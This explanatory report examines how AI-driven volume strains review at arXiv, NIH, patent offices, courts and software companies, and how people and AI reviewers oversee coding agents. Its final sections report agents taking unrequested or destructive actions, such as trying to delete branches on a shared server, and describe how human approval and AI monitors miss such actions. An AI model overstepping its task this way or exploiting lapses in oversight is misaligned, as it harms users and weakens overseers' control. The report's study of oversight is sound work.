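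Counting a paper against every author prevents a group from avoiding the limit by taking turns, but it can harm students. Suppose a professor has already reached a limit of 25 papers, and a student's only paper of the year also carries the professor's name. The student's paper cannot be submitted unless the professor gives up the credit or drops another paper. Excluding it harms the student more, because the professor still has 25 other papers.

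The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged a fee instead. A paper was free if none of its authors were on any other submission, and every other paper cost $100. A student whose co-author is a professor with many other submissions can still submit, provided somebody pays. But the fees for ten extra papers might be a burden for a group without a grant and would matter little to a well-funded lab.

### Six grant applications a year

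Since September 25, 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has allowed each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to submit up to six applications per calendar year. NIH had seen investigators submit large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round, and suspected that AI had generated some of them. *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), which announced the quota, also says that NIH will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed. As at arXiv, the quota is much easier to enforce than the rule about AI, because nobody has to work out how a scientist wrote the application.

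The quota includes renewals and revised versions of rejected applications, so three new projects that each need one revision use up the year's allowance of six. An application with several principal investigators counts against each of them, which gives a scientist near the limit a reason to turn down a joint project. The limit is also serious for people whose salaries depend on grants. If each application has a one-in-five chance, submitting six instead of ten lowers the chance of winning at least one grant from 89% to 74%.

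That calculation holds only if the odds stay the same when everybody submits less. NIH has a fixed budget, so if fewer applications compete for it, each has a better chance. Scientists as a group then win about as many grants as before and spend less time writing and reviewing proposals. A quota on grant applications therefore harms science less than a quota on preprints, because arXiv has no fixed number of places, and other researchers can't read a paper that its author never posts.

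### Proofs that a computer can check

Avasthi would rather see arXiv use AI to increase its review capacity than ration submissions. Papers that link their claims to raw data and code could go through quickly, while others wait for closer inspection. Software could recompute the statistics from the data, though this would not show that the data were genuine.

Mathematicians can check much more by machine, because a proof does not depend on measurements. In the proof checker Lean, an author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before, and rejects the proof if a step is wrong or missing. A referee who trusts the program no longer has to check the proof line by line.

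On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. One person bound by arXiv's monthly limit would need 30 years to submit that many. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Lean, a proof-checking program, would reject a proof that depended on such an error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

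Suppose a referee needs 20 hours per manuscript, 15 of them to check the steps of the proof. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts would then take about 14,400 hours. Machine-checked proofs for 45% of them, about 325, would save some 4,900 hours, a third of the total. If every manuscript had one, refereeing would take three-quarters less time, but people would still need about 3,600 hours for the rest of the review.

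Part of that time goes to checking that the formal theorem means the same as the claim in the paper. If an author writes a definition too narrowly, Lean may correctly verify a theorem about a few easy cases while the paper claims to solve the general problem. Someone also has to judge whether the result is new and important, and explain the idea behind it so that other mathematicians can use it.

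Machine checking would help arXiv less than it would help a journal, because arXiv's moderators do not normally check proofs. They decide whether a paper is a suitable contribution, and a correct proof can still be trivial. If arXiv exempted machine-checked papers from its monthly limit, someone could have an AI model prove a thousand slight variations on a known theorem and submit them all.

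## Patent offices, courts and a proposal to cap review load

arXiv can limit researchers to two papers a month because nobody has a legal right to post there. Patent offices and courts have much less freedom to turn people away. An inventor may file as many applications as they can pay for, and a person with a legal claim may take it to court. If AI multiplies these filings, the institution has to find the hours to deal with them or let people wait.

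### Japan's December surge

Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, up from 30,507 in November and 169% more than a year earlier, according to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The office later revised the December total to 82,197, and counted only 20,776 applications in January 2026 and 22,502 in February. The surge lasted one month but accounts for all of the growth in 2025. The office's *JPO Status Report 2026* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 358,317, which is 51,462 more than in 2024, and December alone brought about 51,600 more than the December before.

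The public doesn't yet know who filed them. Applications typically stay secret for 18 months, according to *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, so most of the December applicants should become visible around June 2027. The official totals do rule out some candidates. Applications from abroad rose only from 69,686 in 2024 to 70,735 in 2025, according to the EU-Japan Centre, so about 98% of the increase came from Japanese applicants. Japan's universities filed fewer than 7,700 applications in every year from 2016 to 2025, so the remaining candidates are mainly companies.

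SoftBank, the technology and investment group, is the most obvious possible source of the December surge. The law firm bulletin Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026) counted 252 published SoftBank applications in 2023, 10,600 in 2025 and 18,315 so far in 2026. Toyota, the largest applicant in 2024, had 5,825 that year. Because of the 18-month delay before publication, most applications published by August 2026 were filed in February 2025 or earlier. The counts therefore show that SoftBank was filing in bulk well before the surge, but they don't show whether it filed in December.

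The timing of a SoftBank contest adds to the suspicion. Between August and October 2025, the company invited students to submit ideas developed with generative AI, for a grand prize of 10 million yen. Under the rules, SoftBank received the rights to new ideas and could turn them into patent applications. Sonoda & Kobayashi expect the contest to increase SoftBank's published applications, but they don't attribute the December surge to it.

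The evidence that AI wrote the applications is also circumstantial. Naito cites a Japanese trade magazine that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Herrera and Criado, writing for a Spanish patent firm in *AI and the patent system*, say the theory of mass filing with AI has gained ground because there is no convincing official explanation. The theory is plausible, because if a patent attorney needs 20 hours to draft an application, 50,000 extra ones would take a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people. But general use of AI would have produced a broader and steadier rise, since the same tools were available in other months and other countries. European applications rose by just 1.4% in 2025, according to Saiganak's *EPO Technology Dashboard 2025 Released*. Most likely, one company or a few decided to file in bulk and used AI to make that affordable.

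Herrera and Criado estimate that the surge could take up at least 25,000 hours of examiners' time, based on a minimum of half an hour for each of 50,000 extra applications. But this work had not reached examiners by the end of 2025, because Japan examines an application only if the applicant requests it within three years and pays a further fee. Applicants made 19,914 examination requests in December, only 6% more than a year earlier, and the total for 2025 fell.

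Applicants have requested examination for about 78% of the applications filed in 2022. At that rate, the December surge would eventually add about 40,000 requests. The Japan Patent Office issued 217,395 first examination decisions in 2025, down from 232,968 in 2024, so 40,000 more would take it over two months. Applicants were already waiting an average of 9.1 months for a first decision, according to Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026).

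The fee may prevent many of those requests. It is 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim (a numbered statement of what the patent would protect), so examining 50,000 applications would cost at least 7.1 billion yen. A company that filed thousands of AI drafts could pay to examine the few that turned out to be valuable and drop the rest. The dropped applications would still do some harm once they were public, because examiners everywhere may have to search them when checking whether a later invention is new, and 50,000 weak documents would make the relevant ones harder to find.

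### People without lawyers in US courts

In US federal courts, the concern is people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer. Researchers who examined 4.5 million civil cases from 2005 to 2026 found a rise in these self-represented litigants. The records include a baseline of almost 18 years before ChatGPT's release. But a count of cases can't show who used AI, how strong their claims were or how much work they made for the court.

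The rise in filings can burden courts and improve access to justice at the same time. Suppose AI helps 100 more people a year bring a claim, each case takes the court ten hours, and 20 of the claims are good. The court has 1,000 more hours of work, or half a year of one person's time, and 20 people obtain a remedy they would otherwise have gone without. Many people would think 50 hours per good claim worthwhile, but if only two of the claims were good, it would be 500 hours. The share of self-represented litigants who win or settle would therefore be more informative than the number of filings. If that share held steady while filings rose, AI would mostly be helping people whose cases were as good as those of earlier litigants.

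AI could also shorten or lengthen the time each case takes. A judge can deal faster with a clear two-page complaint than with a rambling handwritten one, but a chatbot can just as easily produce 60 pages with invented precedents. Lawyers have also cited invented precedents. In a Georgia case that Naito describes, a lawyer's filing cited court decisions that did not exist, and the trial judge relied on them in an order that an appeals court threw out in 2025. That harm came from the content of a single filing, and a restriction on people without lawyers would not have prevented it.

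Naito considers a limit on lawsuits per person much harder to justify than a limit at a journal or patent office, because access to a court is a right. Courts control their workload in narrower ways. US appeals courts limit the length of briefs, and a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its factual and legal claims have support. In California, a person declared a vexatious litigant by a court may need a presiding judge's permission to file a new case without a lawyer. The length limit takes almost no work to enforce, but the permission rule uses some of the judges' time it is meant to save, because somebody has to assess whether the new case has merit.

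### Why hiring falls behind

Hiring more judges or examiners would avoid restrictions, but Naito argues that this can't work for long if load (the number of items times the review time per item) grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount.

Let the load start at *W*₀ and grow at a rate *g*, so that after *t* years it is *W*₀(1 + *g*)^*t*. Let capacity start at *C*₀ and grow each year by a fraction *a* of its original size, so that it is *C*₀(1 + *at*). If *s* is the initial ratio of capacity to load, the two become equal when

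(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* = [ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*)] / ln(1 + *g*)

The time is finite however large *s* and *a* are, because an exponential eventually overtakes any straight line. Consider an office with 100 hours of review time a week and 50 hours of work. Its load grows by 30% a year, and it hires enough people to add ten hours a week every year:

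| Year | Load (hours a week) | Capacity (hours a week) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 120 |
| 3 | 110 | 130 |
| 4 | 143 | 140 |
| 5 | 186 | 150 |
| 10 | 689 | 200 |

The office starts with twice the capacity it needs and becomes overloaded just before the end of the fourth year.

The formula also shows that reducing the load's growth rate has a much larger effect than adding capacity, because the growth rate is in the denominator while capacity enters only through a logarithm. With no further hiring, doubling capacity once postpones the overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. If load at the example office grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, the overload would come after almost ten years instead of four.

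Capacity could keep up if it also grew by a percentage each year, but at 30% a year the office would need nearly 14 times as many reviewers after a decade. Software that makes each reviewer twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the staff, which covers only 2.6 years of growth. More accurate AI may not help either, because it can encourage more submissions. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves its error rate, so the regulator approves one and a half times as many harmful products as before.

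The mathematics is sound, but it assumes growth that continues year after year, which Japan's patent filings do not yet show. They fell from 318,381 in 2016 to 306,855 in 2024, then jumped in one month and dropped back. An office can absorb one jump like that if it has a few years to work through it. Hiring would also be enough if submissions levelled off once everyone who wanted to use AI was using it. The result is therefore a warning about sustained growth, and each institution has to check its own figures to see whether it applies.

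### How Flow-by-Flow would work

Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, is meant to keep review within capacity by counting submissions, without anyone first judging which are good. That judgment would take up reviewers' time if people made it, and an AI that made it could be wrong or open to manipulation. China's patent office, by contrast, has been cracking down on applications it judges "irregular", which made up about 10% of filings in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026).

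Each submission gets a cost score that estimates how much work it will cause. For a patent application, software might count the claims, the pages and the cited references. It divides each count by the typical count for that field, which gives the ratios *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and then multiplies them:

score = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

The weights *w* reflect how strongly each feature affects review time, and the institution would estimate them from its own records. With all weights at one, an application that is twice the typical size in three respects scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An application with ten times the usual claims but a fifth of the usual pages and references scores 10. Without the floor of one it would score 0.4, so an applicant could offset a huge set of claims with a short text. The typical counts come from a fixed period, ideally before generative AI was widespread.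 If the office updated them continuously, the standard for an ordinary application would rise as applications grew.

Each verified submitter also has an allowance. A submission within the allowance and below a set score goes straight into the review queue, and all others take a slower route first. Reviewers work through the queue up to a fixed total, such as 100 hours a week, and carry over what they haven't finished. The cap applies to the hours they actually spend, so if an application takes longer than its score implied, they finish fewer applications that week instead of working more hours.

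Naito sets four requirements for the slower route:

1. Nobody judges the content of a submission on this route.
2. It does not use up reviewers' time.
3. Submitters pay with the time of a verified person, not with money.
4. Every submission carries its own cost, so no single payment or certificate clears a batch.

The first two protect the reviewers. The third is meant to stop people from opening more accounts or paying to get through, and the fourth makes the thousandth submission as costly as the first.

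To show that one system can meet all four, Naito describes a scheme in which submitters wait in an office. The submitter shows identification, waits two hours or more, shows it again and receives a code that admits one submission. The wait grows with the score, so a submission at eight times the threshold needs 16 hours, which the submitter may split into sessions. This resembles the email puzzles, except that a spammer who can hijack a million computers cannot make a million people wait. Naito does not recommend the scheme as it stands and hopes somebody will find a less burdensome one.

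Waiting would deter people who file many low-value submissions, but not those who expect a lot from each one. Suppose a submission at twice the threshold is worth $10,000 and the person who waits earns $30 an hour. The basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to make filing unprofitable. A company filing 50,000 extra applications could also hire people to wait. At two hours per application, the 100,000 hours of waiting would occupy about 50 people for a year, which a large company could easily afford.

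The cap does not prevent a backlog. If demand reaches capacity and then grows by 30% a year for ten more years, reviewers working the same hours can handle only 7% of what people want to submit. The rest must wait, or the institution must keep it out of the queue by some other rule. Naito argues that overload already forces institutions to ration review through delay and careless reading, and that an open rule is easier to challenge. The point about openness is fair, but an open rule does not help a company that must wait eight years for a patent decision it needs to attract investors.

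### Three years gained, under assumptions

Naito simulated how long three approaches would keep load within capacity: adding reviewers, adding a limit on submissions, and the full design, which adds both that limit and the cost score. Naito ran the simulation 100,000 times with different assumptions. Submissions grew by 10–27% a year and the time each one needed by 10–40%. Adding reviewers alone lasted a median of five years, and the full design lasted a median of eight. The median gain was three years, and the full design lasted longer in 91.2% of runs.

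The 91.2% is a share of the assumptions tried, not a probability that the design would work. No institution has tried the cost score, and nobody has compared it with real review times. The result depends heavily on how long the score would keep reducing load before applicants learned to write applications that get around it. Naito drew that period at random from 5 to 50 years, with every length equally likely, so it was under six years in only about one run in 45. If the effect fades within about six years, the full design beats hiring alone in fewer than half of runs, however strong the effect was at first. If the effect is weak and fades in five years, hiring alone beats the full design more often than the reverse.

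The score's effect will quite likely fade quickly. A language model can already shorten a patent application to 15 pages while keeping its scope, and Naito concedes that applicants might learn to defeat the score within one or two years. If they do, and volume grows 10–27% a year, hiring alone outlasts the full design in 43% of runs, while the full design lasts longer in only 25%. The score requires money and staff, which the simulation represents as slower growth in capacity.

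The plain limit on submissions is more reliable. In fast-growing fields, it lasts longer than hiring alone in about 80% of runs, and it never does worse if running it takes no resources from review. It also solves the problem by itself if only the number of submissions grows. But it gives someone with two submissions a month an incentive to make them longer. Even in the simulation's main case, the full design only delays rationing. By year 20, more than 90% of demand exceeds capacity under every approach.

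### What applicants do when claims cost money

Patent offices have long charged by countable features of an application, which partly tests the cost score. The European Patent Office charges for each claim beyond the 15th and each page beyond the 35th. The US office charges for claims beyond 20, for independent claims (those that don't build on another claim) beyond three, and for applications longer than 100 sheets.

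It is reasonable to charge by the number of claims. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 European applications in which those with more claims took longer to examine, whatever the outcome. Applicants also respond to fees. After Europe introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, the number of claims fell, but applicants kept the same breadth of protection by giving up some of the layers of narrower claims beneath the main ones. That probably saved examiners some work with little harm to inventors.

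Where an office charges for one feature of an application, though, applicants can expand another. In the US, where extra claims cost money but extra text costs almost nothing, applications have been getting longer for two decades. After Canada introduced claim fees, patent advisers recommended combining several versions of an invention in one claim. Both examples support Naito's decision to count several features together. They also support the worry that applicants would adapt to the score, since attorneys found these ways around the fees without AI.

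Applicants can avoid a charge on size by splitting an application. Someone with 45 claims pays Europe's claims fee on 30 of them, but could avoid it by filing three applications with 15 claims each and paying the other fees three times. A limit on the number of submissions has the opposite effect, because it encourages people to put more into each one. The two rules therefore work better together, as long as the office can tell which applications come from the same company.

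Japan's experience with a formal rule is more encouraging. Since April 2022 it has prohibited "multi-multi" claims, which refer to several other claims as alternatives when at least one of those claims does the same. For example, if claim 3 refers to claims 1 or 2, and claim 4 refers to claims 1, 2 or 3, then claim 4 is multi-multi, and an examiner has to consider every combination. Sonoda & Kobayashi report that about 65% of applications contained such claims before the ban and about 2.6% did in 2025. The patent office provides free software that applicants can use to find these claims before filing. The rule was easy to enforce and most applicants followed it, though the figures don't show how many hours examiners saved.

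In 2007 the US patent office adopted a stricter limit, which entitled each applicant to no more than five independent claims and 25 claims in total. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009. The episode shows the legal risk of replacing fees with a ceiling. Under a fee system, an applicant who needs 40 claims can pay for the extra 15, but a ceiling may leave part of the invention unprotected. An office that wanted to cap whole applications, as arXiv caps papers, would probably face even stronger opposition. Naito's design avoids an outright refusal by recording each application's legal date when it arrives and delaying only the review. But international patent rules also require offices to grant rights within a reasonable time, so the delay could also be challenged in court.

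### Money, time or chance

Naito rejects money as the main limit because a fee high enough to slow a large company would shut out an inventor working alone, whereas both have 24 hours in a day. But giving up time is harder for some people than for others. A salaried engineer can take an afternoon off to wait, while a shop worker may lose the afternoon's pay. Naito acknowledges that waiting would be hardest for people with disabilities and people who live far from an office. A rich company would pay others to wait, so the scheme would again act as a fee for those who can afford one.

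Fees have another advantage over waiting that Naito's requirements don't account for. An office can use fees to hire examiners, but the hours people spend in a waiting room produce nothing. If 50,000 applications come with 7.1 billion yen in examination fees, they help pay for the work they cause. Fees won't solve the problem if load grows by 30% a year indefinitely and trained examiners are scarce, but they suit a surge like the one in Japan.

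A lottery treats rich and poor applicants equally only if each has one entry. Suppose an office can review 100 applications, 100 inventors file one each, and a company files 900. If the office draws applications at random, the company gets about 90 of the 100 places. If it draws applicants instead and reviews one application from each, nearly every inventor gets a place and the company gets at most one. That is fairer to the inventors, but it ignores how important each application is, and nobody could plan around the result. Naito suggests lotteries, or quotas per submitter, for cases where the necessary wait would become unreasonably long.

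For patents, the fairest of these options is probably a fee that rises with the number of applications from the same owner. An inventor with one or two applications would pay the ordinary fee, while a company with 10,000 would pay much more for the last than for the first. This would answer much of Naito's objection to fees, because the inventor would not pay the higher fees that slow the company. The office would have to count subsidiaries together. A wealthy company could still pay, but its fees would at least fund extra examiners' time for everyone in the queue.

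These methods all suit courts less well. A tenant facing eviction can't wait for a lottery, and a rising fee would penalise someone who has been wronged several times. Naito would exempt urgent proceedings by type, so that nobody has to judge the merits first, and would have staff waive the burden for people who can't bear it. With those exceptions, a court could ration little except the length of filings. A page limit applies to everyone and keeps nobody out, though it is harder to meet without a lawyer to decide what matters. AI may help people without lawyers shorten their complaints.

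## Human review of AI-written code and AI agents' actions

When a company uses AI to write software, its own developers produce the large volume of changes that their colleagues have to review. Unlike a court, the company could reduce this volume at any time, but it pays for the tools because it wants the extra output. Much the same problem arises when a person has to approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. In both cases human review is a safeguard against the AI's mistakes, so a volume that weakens review is dangerous even if most of the output is good.

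### Twice as much code per reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Each active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The study compares developers with colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months, and attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once and may have had other causes.

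The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Over the same period, the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives rough figures for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

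| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold. AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, which left few changes entirely unchecked. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. The company may not be unusual, since Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 accepted pull requests by AI agents. That sample is small, though, and the developer who ran the agent may have read the code.

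AI-written code was as likely to get a human review as other code by the same author in the same month, and it took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. Human review declined for all code as the volume rose, which suggests reviewers were overloaded rather than less careful with AI-written code. The decline was also partly management's choice, because late in the study the company began letting AI review and automatically approve some changes. Those changes moved quickly, but the wait for a human review with comments never returned to its earlier length.

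### What reverts reveal

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had begun accepting a lot of code that visibly broke its product, developers would have had to undo more of it.

But developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing the fault. Often they fix it with another change instead. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He et al. can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, though pull request authors were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix within two weeks. Developers also can't revert a change because of a security flaw until somebody finds the flaw, and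 one of curl's went unnoticed for eleven years. Code that works but that nobody on the team understands may never be reverted.

The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and their share fell only because the number of other pull requests grew faster. If each revert followed an outage, customers would have had more outages.

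The share may also have stayed stable for a more favourable reason, either because the human reviews that disappeared had caught few serious faults or because AI reviewers caught the faults that humans would have found. The company could check by having experienced developers thoroughly review a random sample of the changes that only AI had reviewed, and counting the faults they found.

### More code than releases

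Much of the extra code that AI produces does not reach users as new releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With the newest tools added to the older ones, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects each developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

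The study attributes the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. It estimates that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at these stages, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, the relation is

output = (½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort that goes into the later stages, both starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26.

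The data do not show that the gap comes from people using the later stages to reject or repair bad code, which would be reassuring. Pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so each release contained nearly twice as many changes. A team that publishes a new version every Friday, regardless of how much code is waiting, would produce the same pattern without more careful checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests accepted fell only from 91% to 85%, so reviewers there held back little of the extra code.

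### Approving requests from agents

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which cannot get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it checks.

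An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. This fits older research, summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), showing that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

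The testers worked in a practice environment with no files of their own to lose, so developers would probably be more careful with real projects. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. And Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells the automatic reviewer it compared with the testers. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous ones.

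Some users stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which the study attributes to the hundreds of requests per session that users would otherwise have to answer. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. Fewer requests would not have helped in those cases, because even an alert user could not have judged the command.

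Experienced users of coding agents tend to approve fewer actions in advance and rely more on watching the agent work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps instead of 5%. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is drifting off course, but a person can't react in time to stop a command that deletes a database in one second.

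Fewer requests do not always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who ruled on all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group ruled on only ten, because an AI model had let the other eight through, and blocked 53.9%. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and participants may have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the result suggests that people often approve a request because it sounds helpful, however many others they have seen.

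### Checking 50 actions a day

Suppose a person can carefully check 50 of an agent's actions a day and chooses them at random. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and one of them is harmful, the person has a 5% chance of catching it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and one is harmful, the chance falls to 0.5%, although the person works just as hard and just as well.

The number of harmful actions will probably grow with the volume too. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes ten harmful ones. The reviewer still finds at least one on about 5% of days, so nothing seems to have changed, but about ten harmful actions a day now go unnoticed instead of one.

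Random checks are much better at finding a recurring fault than a one-off error. If an agent mishandles one action in 100, a reviewer who checks 50 random actions a day has a 39% chance of seeing an example on the first day and a 92% chance within five days, however many actions the agent takes. A company can therefore use random checks to learn about an agent's recurring faults, but not to prevent a single disastrous deletion.

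### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most coding assistants probably fall outside this group. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

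Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee 10,000 decisions a day. But the provider that designs a system usually doesn't decide how many cases a customer gives each employee. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Workload is an important part of that context.

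The article comes closest to limiting volume in its rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The rule sets no minimum time for a check, but if each took five minutes, 1,000 matches a day would require about 21 people.

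These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the start date is August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### Reducing what people have to check

Slowing agents down helps little unless the limit is very low. A person who checks 50 actions a day would have at least an even chance of catching a single harmful one only if the agent took no more than 100 a day. Such a limit is acceptable for short tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened, few enough for a person to check them all. But the limit would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work through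 the night.

A company can instead ask people to approve fewer but more important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They evidently read the plans, though many rejections may reflect taste rather than danger. A sensible plan can still go wrong in the details. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server.

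Approving a plan is therefore safer if the agent must also ask before any step that nobody can undo, such as one that could leak a password. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings for such steps, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests giving developers a way to undo other steps. An edit hardly needs approval if a developer can restore yesterday's files with one command, because a bad edit then wastes only a few minutes.

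Users could also make some decisions in advance by setting general rules, but they may not want to. A third group in Yan's experiment could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. They blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far.

Reviewers are likely to catch more harmful actions in the same hours if they check the riskiest actions first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage, and 720 needed to go outside it. If one of the 10,000 actions is harmful and it is among those 720, a reviewer who checks 50 of the 720 has a 7% chance of catching it, compared with 0.5% for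 one who checks 50 of all 10,000. However, the reviewer will never see a harmful action that the sorting rule treats as safe.

AI reviewers do the most to reduce what people have to check. In the OpenAI example, a separate AI model examined the 720 actions and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

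### Whether AI review makes limits unnecessary

The case for relying on AI review is strong. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did equally well early and late in a session. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with AI review, although users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Requiring a person to approve each command would cost more and prevent less harm. If AI can check everything without becoming less accurate, a company has little reason to limit its output to what people can read.

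A constant error rate produces more errors as volume grows. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the AI reviewer misses 11% of those. At a million actions a day, 11 dangerous ones get through, and at ten million, 110 do. To keep the number at 11 at the higher volume, the company would have to cut the miss rate to 1.1%.

Adding a second AI reviewer would achieve roughly that if the two made mistakes independently, since 11% of 11% is 1.2%. But they may well make the same mistakes. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real actions that had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Another copy of the model would probably make the same error. A flaw in a widely used reviewer also affects every customer who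 relies on it, not just one project as a tired developer's lapse would.

Research on scientific papers also suggests that different AI reviewers tend to find similar problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that 20.9% of criticisms overlapped between AI reviewers, compared with 3.4% between human reviewers and 5.1% between a human and an AI. A careful person therefore adds more to an AI reviewer than another AI does, at least for papers, but a person who clicks through requests without checking them adds very little. Anthropic's AI reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

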